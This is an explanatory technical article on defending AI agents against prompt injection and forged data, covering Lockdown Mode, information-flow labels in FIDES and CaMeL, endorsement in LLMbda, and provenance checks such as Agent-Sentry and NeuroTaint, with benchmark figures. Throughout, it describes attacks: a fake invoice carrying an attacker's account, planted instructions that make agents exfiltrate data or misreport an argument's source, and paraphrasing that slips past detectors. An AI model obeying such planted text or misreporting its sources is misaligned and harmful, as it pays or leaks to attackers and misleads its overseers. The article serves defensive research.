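The index doesn't close the leak that Paul used. *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, notes that an attacker could publish a set of pages, wait for the crawler to find them, and then get ChatGPT to choose which ones to visit. OpenAI's technical paper acknowledges this. The post suggests preventing the agent from visiting the same address twice in a session, which would make it harder to send a long message with only a few pages.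 According to the post, ChatGPT also appears to treat an address the user enters as safe for that session, so pasted text remains a problem.

### Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode goes further by stopping most requests from reaching outside servers. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced this optional setting for organisations in February, and OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts in June. With it on, ChatGPT can browse only stored copies of web pages, so no live browsing request leaves OpenAI's network. If an attacker's page gets ChatGPT to choose one link over another, the attacker learns nothing because their server never receives a request.

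According to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*, this protection turns off agent mode and deep research, stops ChatGPT from downloading files and may leave search results out of date. Users can switch it off for a single chat, which is convenient, but a site could try to persuade them to do so.

OpenAI doesn't guarantee that Lockdown Mode prevents every leak. The setting does not affect network access in Codex, where an agent may be handling source code and access keys. In workplaces that manage their own accounts, administrators decide which connected apps remain available. An app that can post a message or edit a shared document could still carry private data to an attacker who can see the result, so OpenAI advises administrators against enabling such actions unless they are sure who can see the results.

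It also does little to keep false information out. A stored copy of a web page can contain the same attacker's account number as the live page, and ChatGPT can repeat it to the user. OpenAI likewise says that a match in its public index does not mean the page is trustworthy.

### Who can add to the list

An exact match shows that a string has been in a certain place before, but not that whoever put it there deserved trust. A match is often enough when checking for leaks, because the aim is to establish that the model did not put a secret into the address. If the address existed before the conversation began, its text can't contain what the user said in that conversation, even if the author of the page is malicious.

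The same test can give the wrong result for incoming text. Suppose a payment tool used web_fetch's rule and accepted only account numbers that had already appeared in the conversation. It would catch a number that the model had invented or miscopied, but it would accept the attacker's number from the fake invoice, because the email contains that exact number.

ScopeGate also compares strings, but it would refuse that payment because only the operator can add an account to its list. Anyone who can email the bookkeeper can add a number to the conversation, and anyone who can publish a web page can try to get an address into a public index. The security of each check therefore depends on who can add to the collection it searches.

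Before adding a new supplier's account to the approved list, the bookkeeper could confirm it by phone, using a number that didn't come from the same email. In the *MobileProbe* case, the attacker also supplied the phone number.

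## Labels that follow data through an agent

An approved list can stop the fake invoice because a company can write down its suppliers' accounts in advance. For values that nobody can list in advance, the harness can attach a label to each value that records whether untrusted parties could have influenced it. The harness then checks this integrity label before a tool uses the value. This resembles Perl's taint mark, but the harness also needs a rule for labelling what a language model writes.

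### Marks that the model has to read

Earlier defences put the marks in the text itself. Delimiters are lines or symbols that show where an email or web page begins and ends. In 2024, Microsoft researchers proposed datamarking, which puts a special character between the words of untrusted text so that the model can recognise the text as untrusted at any point. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues point out in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) that such techniques generally rely on behaviour the model has learned and give no firm guarantee.

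An attacker can imitate a delimiter by writing a fake closing delimiter into an email, much as a web page can forge the user's label in a flattened conversation. Datamarking is harder to imitate because the harness marks every word the attacker writes. But the payment tool needs an account number in plain digits, so the model drops the marks when it copies the number. The marks may stop a model from following a planted instruction, but the fake invoice doesn't contain one.

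A label kept by the harness is a separate field that the model never writes, so text in an email can't change it, whatever the text looks like.

### How FIDES combines labels

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that labels all the data an agent handles. An integrity label marks the data as trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and a confidentiality label lists who may read it.

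When the harness derives something from several pieces of data, it combines their labels with an operation called a join, written ⊔. For integrity, one untrusted input is enough to make the result untrusted:

T ⊔ T = T, T ⊔ U = U, U ⊔ U = U.

For confidentiality, the join keeps only the readers that all the inputs share. Suppose the bookkeeper and the supplier may read an email, and the bookkeeper and the sales manager may read a budget. Then only the bookkeeper may read a note based on both.

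The user's request and the developer's system prompt normally start as trusted. Each tool labels the data it returns, field by field if necessary, so an email's identifier can be trusted while its body is not. The model's output gets the join of the labels on everything in its input, because the harness can't determine which parts the model used. A tool's result gets the join of the labels on the call, its arguments and any stored data the tool read.

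Before running a tool, the harness checks the labels against a policy. Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. The first is for consequential actions, such as payments, and requires the choice of tool and every argument to be trusted:

ℓ(call) ⊔ ℓ(argument 1) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(argument *n*) = T.

The second policy requires that every recipient of a piece of information is allowed to read it. A developer can also accept actions that meet either policy. *Flowsh* (2026) applies the same labels to a command shell for agents. It explains that accepting either policy lets the user deliberately send private data to someone outside the usual list of readers, while preventing a stranger's email from making the agent do so.

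### The invoice, step by step

In an ordinary agent, the model reads every tool result. The bookkeeper's request has the label T and the email body has the label U, so after the agent reads the email, the conversation has the label T ⊔ U = U. Everything the model writes from then on is untrusted, including the payment call, so the first policy blocks that call. The policy would also block a payment to the honest supplier and every other consequential action in the rest of the conversation.

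FIDES avoids this by hiding the email from the planning model, which chooses the tool calls. When a tool result would lower the conversation's integrity, the harness stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass that name as a tool argument, and the harness inserts the contents when it runs the tool.

But the payment tool needs an account number, and the variable holds a whole email. FIDES therefore has a second, quarantined model, which can read hidden data but can't use tools. The planning model sends it a question about a variable, and the harness stores the answer in a new variable, labeled with the join of the labels involved. The later system *SPA* (2026) has a similar rule, so an attacker can't remove the untrusted label from text by having the quarantined model rewrite it.

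| Step | New value | Integrity label |
|---|---|---|
| The bookkeeper asks the agent to pay the invoice | Request | T |
| The mail tool returns the email | Body, in variable 1 | U |
| The quarantined model finds the account | Account, in variable 2 | T ⊔ U = U |
| The quarantined model finds the amount | Amount, in variable 3 | T ⊔ U = U |
| The planning model chooses the payment tool | Choice of tool | T |
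| The harness inserts the account and amount | Complete call | T ⊔ U ⊔ U = U |

The first policy blocks this call too, because it checks the labels on the arguments. But in their benchmark tests, Costa and colleagues used a weaker policy for sending money, which checked only the label on the choice of tool. That label is T, so the weaker policy would let the agent pay the attacker. Neither policy distinguishes honest invoices from fake ones.

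A better solution is to set different rules for different arguments. Costa and colleagues suggest that a messaging tool could require a trusted recipient but accept untrusted text. *Trident* (2026) applies this idea to an invoice. Its payment rule accepts an untrusted amount up to a cap, while integrity labels prevent payments to untrusted recipients. Under this rule, the bookkeeper's agent would have to take the account number from a trusted source, such as the company's supplier register. An attacker could at most inflate a payment to a real supplier.

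This all depends on data being labeled correctly at the start. If the mail tool trusted every message from a colleague's address, a worm's second copy would arrive with the label T. Costa and colleagues mention that a system might upgrade a document's label after a prompt-injection classifier has checked it. That would be risky here, because the fake invoice contains no instructions for a classifier to find.

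### Passing data on without retyping it

When a user asks an agent to forward three emails, FIDES can insert the stored text into the outgoing message from a variable. The planning model writes only the variable's name, so long or repetitive text can't cause a copying error. The harness also keeps the label attached to the text, and the planning model never reads any instructions in the emails.

A variable passes on an attacker's account number as exactly as a supplier's, and the planning model can't detect anything odd about the number because it is hidden from that model. The quarantined model still has to copy the number from the email one token at a time, so it can make mistakes. An attacker can also manipulate its answer. In an example from Costa and colleagues, an email instructs it to produce an empty summary.

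Hiding data also creates a problem when the next step depends on the contents. Suppose the user asks the agent to check for a meeting request and create a calendar entry if there is one. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model to a yes-or-no answer about whether a request exists. The planning model may read that answer, while the meeting's details stay in a variable.

The harness records the answer's type in the label, because types differ in how much information they can carry. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit and a choice from a short list only a few, while free text has no fixed limit. An attacker may control a yes-or-no answer but can't use it to write a new instruction, so a policy can allow a consequential action after an untrusted yes or no but not after untrusted free text.

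The limit applies to each question separately, so the answers can add up. In principle, 34 yes-or-no answers can convey any ten-digit account number. *Trident* addresses this with budgets for how much untrusted information the planning model can learn.

### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. They treated a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. The attacks planted instructions that named the agent's own tools. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES with its policy checks turned off. None succeeded with the checks on. (These counts leave out cases that the researchers considered misjudged, such as a tool call that the benchmark counted as a success although the policy had blocked it.)

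The next table shows the share of tasks that agents completed with o1, the stronger of the two models, when there was no attack.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 70.0% | 82.0% | 96.2% | 87.6% |
| Ordinary, with checks | 48.0% | 75.0% | 37.5% | 17.1% |
| FIDES, no checks | 77.5% | 75.0% | 78.8% | 79.0% |
| FIDES, with checks | 64.5% | 68.0% | 56.2% | 54.3% |

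On average across the four areas, the ordinary agent completed 84% of tasks without policy checks and 44% with them. FIDES completed 78% without the checks and 61% with them. Hiding data therefore lowered FIDES's completion rate by about 6 percentage points, and enforcing the policies lowered it by another 17.

Many of the lost tasks failed because the policy is designed to block them. Several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, such as scheduling a payment. The file is untrusted, so once the planning model reads it, the policy blocks the payment. Better models may use variables more reliably than GPT-4o and o1, which are now old, but they can't complete tasks that the policy forbids.

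The perfect security score applies to planted instructions. It is little evidence of protection against false data, because the payment policy in the tests ignored the labels on arguments. The tested version also lacked the restricted answers, so the tests didn't measure how many more tasks those answers would allow or what attacks they might let in.

### CaMeL and plans written in advance

CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, also separates a planning model from a quarantined one. The main difference is that the planning model in FIDES chooses one step at a time, while CaMeL's writes a complete Python program from the user's request and the tool descriptions before the agent fetches any untrusted data.

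For the invoice, the program would search for the email, have the quarantined model extract the account and the amount, and call the payment tool. An interpreter runs the program and gives each value labels called capabilities. These record where the value came from and who may read it, and policies check them at each tool call. Peters-Gill and colleagues explain that untrusted data can determine which branch of the program runs but can't add a branch that the planning model did not write.

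The plan alone therefore prevents an email from adding a second payment, but it doesn't block the attacker's account number, which the program requests as part of its normal work. Only a policy on the payment tool's recipient can stop a payment to that account.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, ran CaMeL with and without its policies on AgentDojo's banking tasks, using GPT-5.2 and MiMo-v2.5. Without policies, 5 of 622 attacks succeeded, and with them none of 588 did. The policies also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 67% to 38% with GPT-5.2 and from 71% to 38% with MiMo-v2.5. The security gain was small partly because, in about two thirds of the benchmark's banking cases, the attack needs tool calls or files that a plan for the user's task would never include. A plan gives less protection against forged data, and the strict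 version of CaMeL that stopped Choi and colleagues' attacks also kept many ordinary tasks from being completed.

CaMeL's extra model calls make it more expensive to run. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that it used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median AgentDojo task. FIDES can cost far more than CaMeL on long tasks. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports costs of $5.40 for CaMeL and $76.07 for FIDES on 17 computer-use tasks. FIDES probably cost more because it returns to its planning model after every step.

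Garby and colleagues also found flaws in how CaMeL tracks labels. In one case, an ordinary line of code that inserted an untrusted value into a piece of text made the value count as trusted. The harness itself laundered the value, which shows that keeping labels outside the model isn't enough if the software mishandles them.

### One agent's data becomes another's instructions

Labels can also disappear when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL but with no policies set. A coordinating agent received a request to send Julie a Slack message summarizing the job applicants. It got the applicants' details from a database agent and passed a summary to a notification agent.

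The database contained a planted instruction to email the details to an outside address. The first two agents hid this text from their planning models. But the coordinator's program inserted the summary into a sentence that told the notification agent what to do. The notification agent treated the whole sentence as its user's request, so its planning model read the planted instruction and added the email to its plan.

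Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted values through separate channels, so the receiving agent's planning model sees only the instructions. In their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time when each agent had its own CaMeL, and never with multi-CaMeL. Agents using multi-CaMeL completed fewer ordinary tasks, though the drop was small for the strongest models.

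### If any input can influence any output

The main objection to labels is that they spread too far. Any token in a model's input may affect any token in its output, so almost everything in a long conversation ends up with the label U. This problem is known as over-tainting or label creep. It can greatly reduce an agent's performance, as shown by the ordinary agent's fall from 96% to 38% on banking tasks.

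Besides hiding data in variables, a system can divide the work among agents. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) finds that giving sensitive tools to specific agents can reduce the loss. For example, an agent that makes payments but never reads the mailbox stays trusted until another agent sends it something from an email.

A harness can also try to keep only the labels of messages the answer depends on. Costa and colleagues describe a method from *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui and others, 2024). It looks for a smaller set of messages that gives a similar answer, then has the model answer again with only those messages in its input. Suppose a conversation contains a stranger's newsletter and the company's supplier register, and the bookkeeper asks for a supplier's phone number. The model can answer from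 the register alone, so the new answer has the label T. If the bookkeeper asks for an account number that appears only in an email, the method can't drop the email's label, because the model needs the email to answer.

*Sightline* (2026) also keeps only the labels of inputs that affect a tool call. In its tests, the method removed significantly more label creep than six of seven alternatives, and no attack got past the integrity policy. It kept the labels for almost all the attacks' effects on tool calls, which is weaker than the cautious rule's guarantee of never dropping a label.

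### Measuring influence in bits

Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, replace the yes-or-no question of influence with a measurement. A model turns each token into a list of numbers before processing it. GIF calculates how much the probabilities of the next token would change if the numbers for a particular passage shifted slightly. Its score for a passage is

GIF = ½ Σ log(1 + *τλ*ᵢ),

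where *τ* sets the size of the shift and each *λ*ᵢ measures the output's sensitivity to a shift in one direction. If no shift changes the output, every *λ*ᵢ is zero and so is the score.

In the paper's example, a company tells an agent to recommend only applicants with at least five years of relevant experience. One applicant has two years, but their CV contains an instruction to recommend them anyway at a salary of $200,000, and the agent does. GIF attributes 82 bits of influence on the recommendation to that instruction, 27 to the company's criteria and 16 to the rest of the text.

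GIF also detected a copied address that the AgentDojo benchmark's scoring had missed. An attacker planted a passage to make an agent send a particular email to a certain address. The agent used the address but sent the wrong text, so AgentDojo counted the attack as a failure. GIF traced 31% of the information in the recipient field to the planted passage.

Štorek and colleagues tested how well the scores separate runs in which an attack or a leak succeeded from runs in which none did. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, GIF averaged about 0.87, while GPT-5.5 averaged about 0.78 when asked to identify the influential text. GIF cost about $16 on average and GPT-5.5 about $148. The scoring gave both methods some help because it used the researchers' knowledge of which passages were malicious or private. GIF needs access to a model's internals, but a small open model could stand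 in for one 200 times larger with almost no loss of accuracy.

A proof shows that GIF doesn't underestimate the true flow of information for very small shifts. The proof doesn't cover much larger changes, such as replacing one account number with another.

A high score is also not evidence of harm, because the digits in a payment call should depend heavily on the digits in the invoice, whoever wrote them. GIF could show that the account number came from the email, but the harness would still need a policy, a person or another model to decide whether that was acceptable. Štorek and colleagues used another model for this decision.

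### Masking the untrusted parts of a web page

Web pages mix trusted and untrusted text, and an agent that has to look at a page can't have all of it hidden. In July 2026, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues proposed hiding only the parts that the site's owner can't vouch for, such as reviews and comments (*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*). The harness replaces each of these parts with a placeholder, and the agent still sees the menus, the buttons and the owner's text.

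If the agent needs something from a hidden part, it asks a quarantined model a question and specifies the type of answer: yes or no, a number, a date or an item from a list. A hidden comment that tells the agent to log in at another site can't get through, because none of these types can contain it.

The researchers tested three models on 100 tasks across ten websites they had built. Masking hardly affected how many tasks the agents completed, even when a task required hidden content. The median cost per task rose by 5% to 84%, though about 15% of tasks became cheaper, perhaps because the agent saw less clutter. None of the benchmark attacks succeeded.

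Some tasks on GitLab, a real site for software projects, needed free text, such as a description of a requested feature. The agents could complete these tasks only when the quarantined model was allowed to return text. A user had to approve it first, so the safety of this step depends on the user's judgement.

An attacker can still supply a wrong answer of the right type, for example by making the quarantined model report that an ordinary issue is critical. If the agent must choose among several items, this can lead it to act on the attacker's item. Types also give little protection to account numbers, because an account number made up only of digits could pass as an integer, and the attacker could supply any account number of that form.

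The guarantee requires correct labels for every part of the page, because a single mislabeled place where an attacker can write is enough to break it. Site owners could write rules that assign the labels, and 15 to 30 rules were enough for each of three large sites. The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the rules from the page's structure, with all the text removed so that nobody could plant instructions for it. Its rules missed none of the kinds of untrusted content on Reddit, but about 7% on Booking.com and 10% on GitLab.

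### When endorsement becomes laundering

Strict labels would prevent an agent from acting on anything an outsider wrote. Endorsement avoids this by raising a value's label from U to T. Garby and colleagues study endorsement with LLMbda, a small programming language for agents that they introduced in February. Every value in LLMbda has a label, and a program can raise a label only with the explicit command `endorse`, so a reviewer can find each place where this happens.

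One example is an agent that sorts incoming email. The quarantined model assigns the email to a category, and the program endorses the category so it can appear in the subject line of a reply. If there are eight categories, the attacker controls at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The program has to check that the answer is one of the eight, since otherwise the endorsement would let through whatever the quarantined model wrote.

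LLMbda also takes into account why the program reached the command. Let *pc* be the label of the decisions that led there. The endorsed value then has the integrity label

ℓ(result) = *pc* ⊔ ℓ(target),

where the target is the label the program asks for. If a trusted plan always runs the command, the result is T ⊔ T = T. If the command runs only because an untrusted email contained the word "urgent", the result is U ⊔ T = U, and the endorsement has no effect. Code that a model writes after reading untrusted text has the same limitation, so an attacker can't simply have it endorse the attacker's data.

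An earlier mistaken endorsement can remove this protection. If a program endorses a web page and then gives it to a model that writes code, the harness treats that code as trusted, so any further endorsements in it take full effect. Garby and colleagues suggest permanently marking every endorsed value and stopping the program if it tries to endorse a marked value again. This prevents a chain of endorsements, but the first one can still be wrong.

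Endorsement was tested with Randori, an agent that writes its plan before it sees any real data and can include endorsements in the plan. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, it completed 36 of 48 runs with GPT-5.2. Without endorsement, completed runs fell from 36 to 30 with Qwen3.7-plus and from 31 to 26 with MiMo-v2.5. The samples are small, but three of the 16 banking tasks require the agent to act on an untrusted file, which it cannot do without endorsement.

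Only two of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded, and both used the same method. As with the fake invoice, the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The payment went through because the plan endorsed the details from the file. The labels blocked the attack when endorsement was turned off.

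Garby and colleagues argue that the user's request justifies such an endorsement, because someone who asks an agent to pay the bill in a file has chosen to trust the file. But the user meant to trust whoever was supposed to write it. The plan raised the label before anyone had checked who had written the file, so the endorsement marked the attacker's text as trusted, even though the program contained a clear record of the command.

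The company's supplier register would allow a safer endorsement. If it lists 40 suppliers, the quarantined model can choose one of the 40 names, and the harness can look up that supplier's account. The email then controls at most about 5.3 bits (log₂ 40) of the decision, compared with about 33 bits for a free choice of a ten-digit account number. A forged invoice could still make the agent pay the wrong supplier, but it couldn't introduce an account that isn't in the register.

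## Tracing each tool argument back to its source

An integrity label shows whether outsiders could have influenced an account number, but not which email the number came from or whether the model copied, changed or invented it. Several systems from 2026 record those details for each tool argument. A harness can use the record to allow or block a call, and an investigator can later use it to find where a bad value entered.

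### A graph for one email

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) describes a defence that builds such a record while an agent works. For each argument, it stores the value, its sources and one of three types. A verbatim value is an exact copy of something in the source, a derived value is a changed version, and a generated value is one the model wrote itself.

Suppose the bookkeeper asks an agent to read the paper supplier's latest email and send Dana a one-sentence summary. The agent looks up Dana in the company's contacts, finds the email and sends the summary.

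| Call | Argument | Source | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search contacts | Name: Dana | User's request | Verbatim |
| Search mailbox | Query: paper supplier | User's request | Verbatim |
| Send email | Recipient: Dana's address | Contact search | Verbatim |
| Send email | Subject: "Supplier update" | None | Generated |
| Send email | Body: the summary | Mailbox search | Derived |

The request and the three calls are the nodes of a graph. Each arrow runs from a source to the call that used it and is labeled with the argument's name. Two paths lead from the request to the outgoing email. The path through the contacts supplies the recipient, and the path through the mailbox supplies the body.

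Now suppose the supplier's email tells the agent to send the summary to an outside address, and the model obeys. The recipient's arrow then starts at the mailbox search, which the developers have marked as returning outsiders' text. This change appears in the graph regardless of how the attacker worded the instruction. The body comes from the mailbox in both cases, so a rule against any untrusted argument would also block the legitimate summary.

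### Three layers of checks

Agent-Sentry examines each call that has lasting effects, such as sending mail or money, before it runs. The first layer takes 17 measurements, mostly from the graph, such as how many sensitive arguments come from untrusted tools. XGBoost, a classifier that combines many small decision trees, uses these measurements to estimate the probability that the call is part of an attack. The call runs if the probability is below 0.33, and the harness blocks it if the probability is 0.66 or higher. Another version replaces the classifier with combinations of 11 hand-written tests.

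Calls in between go to the second layer, a list of recipients, account numbers and similar values from earlier legitimate runs. This layer allows a call if its values are on the list and came from trusted sources. It passes all other calls to a third layer, a language model that acts as judge. The judge is given the user's request, the proposed call, the recorded sources and short excerpts from the untrusted text. It decides whether each value came from ordinary content or from a passage that gives the agent orders.

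Checking sources as well as values helps when the same value is right in one task and wrong in another. In one test agent's tasks, a colleague called Lily is sometimes a legitimate recipient and sometimes the attacker's chosen recipient. A fixed list of approved addresses would either allow the attack or block the legitimate emails. In the attack, Agent-Sentry refers the email to the judge because Lily's address came from untrusted text, and the judge blocks it because the user never asked for an email.

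### Attacks blocked and work lost

Existing benchmarks had too few legitimate runs to train a classifier. Sequeira and Iqbal therefore had a model generate 757 tasks for seven agents, including ones for banking, email and shopping, along with thousands of rewordings. The resulting Agent-Sentry Bench has 3,299 legitimate runs and 2,081 successful attacks. They tested the defence by replaying these runs and then, without further training, tested it on runs of the original, hand-written tasks.

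| Test | First layer | Legitimate runs allowed | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks from Agent-Sentry Bench | XGBoost | 96.4% | 96.8% |
| New tasks from Agent-Sentry Bench | Hand-written tests | 89.3% | 95.3% |
| Original tasks | XGBoost | 64.4% | 90.9% |
| Original tasks | Hand-written tests | 79.1% | 95.0% |

The 95.1% and 94.3% in the paper's abstract come from rules fitted and tested on the same runs. Even the tests on new tasks reused the same attack goals, so they are weaker evidence about unfamiliar attacks.

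The drop on the original tasks matters for the bookkeeper because those tasks often require the agent to take a recipient or an account number from a file, as in "pay the bill". In the graph, an honest payment of this kind looks much like an attack. In the generated tasks, the request more often includes at least one sensitive value. An office whose users mostly leave such details to the agent should expect results closer to the lower figures.

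The judge alone did about as well as the full system on Agent-Sentry Bench, allowing 98.0% of legitimate runs and blocking 95.4% of attacks. The graph's main benefits there were speed and less exposure to the attacker's text. The full system consulted the judge on 3.1% of calls and added about 0.07 seconds to an average run, compared with 2.4 seconds for the judge alone. The judge's performance also depended heavily on its prompt, and with a simpler one it allowed 82.0% of legitimate runs and blocked 75.5% of attacks.

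### When the model reports its own sources

The record's reliability depends on who or what supplies it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, distinguishes records by their origin. The harness can log an event itself, a person or model can infer a connection afterwards, or the agent can declare one. The survey ranks declared records as the weakest.

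Agent-Sentry relies on the model to declare each argument's source and type. The harness logs the calls and their results, but the model fills in these two extra fields, which the harness removes before the tool runs. An attacker's email could therefore supply an outside address and also tell the model to report that the address came from the company's contacts. If the model complied, the graph would look like one in which the address had come from the contacts.

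Agent-Sentry compares these reports with the raw text. It counts the arguments that appear word for word in any earlier untrusted result, whatever source the model named. The version with hand-written tests also checks for values that the model says it copied from a trusted source but that are missing from that source and present in untrusted text. Either check would detect the outside address. Agent-Sentry also treats a source that doesn't exist as hostile. The first layer uses these findings to make its decision, so one of them alone may not be enough to block a call.

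The comparisons ignore capitalization but otherwise require exact matches. If the model adds spaces to an account number, the search can miss the number. The check for falsely named sources applies only when the model marks a value as verbatim, so a model that marks the same value as derived avoids the check.

A truthful report of an argument's source can also mislead. Suppose the agent passes the attacker's account number through the company's own formatting tool, as in one of Louck's examples. The model can then correctly name the formatting tool as the source. The measurements of untrusted sources cover only the previous step, and the count of consecutive untrusted steps restarts at a trusted tool. The text search fails because the tool adds spaces to the number. The judge might still flag the call, but only if the call seems doubtful enough to be sent to it.

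Sequeira and Iqbal acknowledge that their checks "reduce rather than eliminate" dependence on the model's own reports. They tested attacks with varied wording but did not test attacks on the source fields.

A harness can instead work out the sources itself. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents PACT, which looks for matching text, applies rules for common changes and asks a model about the remaining cases. Like *Trident*, PACT applies different rules to different arguments of a call. When given the correct sources, PACT made no mistakes in the paper's diagnostic tests. On 20 real tools, where it had to infer the sources, it was right 77.4% of the time.

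When an argument's source is uncertain, PACT defaults to the less trustworthy one, so many of its errors should block legitimate work rather than let attacks through. Its results on the AgentDojo benchmark fit this. With the three strongest models, it stopped every attack, but the agents completed only 38–46% of ordinary tasks.

### A correct record of a fake invoice

Even a perfect source record doesn't settle whether the bookkeeper should pay. Agent-Sentry's instructions to its judge include an example in which a user asks the agent to pay an electricity bill from a file. The file lists an amount and an account and contains no orders to the agent, so the judge should allow the payment. The fake invoice fits the same description. Sequeira and Iqbal say that their method won't reliably stop a realistic invoice with the attacker's account number on it.

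Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters*, also check whether a source is permitted to supply a value. Before examining the proposed call, their system, AuthorityFlow, uses the user's request and the tool descriptions to determine which sources may establish which facts, so the attacker's value can't influence these permissions. It then traces each argument to a passage and accepts the value only if the passage supports it and the source is permitted to supply it. For example, an email might be allowed to supply the supplier's name but not the account number.

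The test ran 144 tasks, each with and without an attack that changed only the arguments of a tool call the user wanted. With Qwen3.6-27B as the agent, AuthorityFlow cut successful attacks from 93% to 9%. Without an attack, task completion fell from 90% to 83%. Under attack, the agent completed only 27% of tasks, because blocking a wrong value doesn't supply the right one. A repair step that looked for another value raised this to 58%.

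AuthorityFlow needs a trustworthy source that the attacker can't change. If the company has no register and the user tells the agent to use whatever account the email gives, the email is the permitted source and the payment goes through. AuthorityFlow also uses a language model to interpret the request and trace the values, so both steps can go wrong.

### One sentence in three versions

How hard a source is to trace depends on what the model did to the text. Suppose a stranger's email contains the sentence "Finance approved the supplier's new account on Tuesday", and the agent passes the claim on to a colleague. The table shows how many of the sentence's eight words remain in the same order.

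| Version | Sentence in the agent's message | Words that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Finance approved the supplier's new account on Tuesday. | 8 |
| Light edit | On Tuesday, Finance approved the supplier's new bank account. | 6 |
| Paraphrase | The money team has cleared the vendor's changed payment details. | 1 |

An ordinary text search finds the exact copy but misses the light edit, which a measure of overlap finds easily. The paraphrase keeps only the word "the", so software has to compare meanings to find it, and a colleague could have written the same sentence without seeing the email.

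Cai, Wen and Tang (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, combine several methods in NeuroTaint, which audits an agent's log after the work is done. NeuroTaint adds a random marker to outside text when it arrives and later looks for that marker in tool arguments. A match is strong evidence, but a model that copies only an account number leaves the marker behind. NeuroTaint therefore also calculates

overlap = length of the longest common subsequence ÷ length of the shorter text,

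where a common subsequence is a series of items that both texts contain in the same order. Counted in words, the light edit scores 6/8, or 0.75, and the paraphrase 1/8, or 0.125. NeuroTaint's usual threshold is 0.15. An account number copied exactly from a long email scores 1, because the number is the shorter text.

If the overlap is too low, NeuroTaint compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. It also compares sections of a long source separately, because one planted paragraph changes the embedding of a whole web page very little.

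### Influence without any copied words

A stranger's text can also affect an agent's decision without appearing in the tool call's arguments. For example, an email might say that companies must pay their bills early this month. The agent might then pay a real supplier early, using the account and amount from the company's own records, so nothing in the payment call would resemble the email.

When the text comparisons find nothing, NeuroTaint replaces the outside text with a neutral message such as "No relevant information found" and asks a model to predict whether the agent would still have made the call. It doesn't run the agent again. If the answer is no, NeuroTaint reports that the text influenced the decision. The answer would also be no for many legitimate actions, such as paying an honest invoice that the agent found in the outside text.

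The paper's main example of such influence is a poisoned search result that leads an agent to send its research to an outside server. The server's address appears in both the search result and the tool call, so a search for exact matches would have found this case.

NeuroTaint follows text between sessions by storing source labels alongside an agent's memories and restoring the labels when the agent retrieves those memories. In one example, an agent saves a financial forecast and puts its figures into a report three days later. The label links the report to the original document, even though the agent read that document in an earlier session.

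### What string matching found and missed

Cai and colleagues built TaintBench to test whether an auditor can find these connections. It has 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In 200 of the scenarios, outside text reaches or influences a sensitive call. The only other system they tested was FIDES, which tracks labels during a run. The table shows how many of the 200 real connections each system found, grouped by the evidence needed.

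| Evidence needed | Cases | NeuroTaint | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random marker | 15 | 15 | 9 |
| Overlapping text | 45 | 45 | 36 |
| Similar meaning | 85 | 75 | 40 |
| A matching section of a long text | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| Influence on a decision | 40 | 37 | 17 |

NeuroTaint found all 60 cases where markers and overlapping text were enough. Most of its misses involved repeated paraphrasing. It found 28 of the 30 cases that crossed between sessions or agents, compared with 5 for FIDES.

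Overall, NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 connections and raised 16 false alarms. It raised false alarms in all 14 scenarios where the agent's output was on the same subject as the outside text but didn't come from it, and in only two of the other 186 clean scenarios. Comparing meanings therefore seems to work badly when an innocent explanation is most likely, as in an office where many people write about the same project.

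The reported false-alarm rate may also be too low. NeuroTaint required a similarity of 0.95, instead of the usual 0.60, for what the paper calls "safe-control policies". If those policies cover the clean scenarios, as the name suggests, the higher threshold made false alarms less likely in the cases meant to test for them.

FIDES raised 106 false alarms and missed 92 connections, but the comparison is somewhat unfair because FIDES is designed to stop risky calls, which it can do without establishing that particular content moved. It flagged nothing in four of the frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its misses and may mean that the test setup didn't recognise their tools. On two older benchmarks, which test whether an agent's action was unsafe, the two systems scored almost the same.

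### Model calls inside ordinary programs

Many programs that aren't agents also send text to a model and use the reply. Static analysis, which examines code without running it, can follow a value from a web form to a database command, but like a harness, it loses track of the value at a model call. Treating every reply as tainted causes over-tainting here too, while treating none as tainted misses real attacks.

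In *Crossing the NL/PL Divide*, Xu, Meng and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a model's input survives in its output. They collected 4,154 Python files that call a model, had GPT-5.2 fill in plausible inputs, and compared 9,083 inputs with the resulting outputs. They distinguish five levels of survival, subdivided into 24 labels.

| What survives | Example |
|---|---|
| The words | "GDP of France" appears in the answer |
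| The meaning | "Fix the login bug" becomes "Resolve the authentication issue" |
| The main points | A 500-word document becomes two sentences |
| A signal | A product review becomes a score of 4 |
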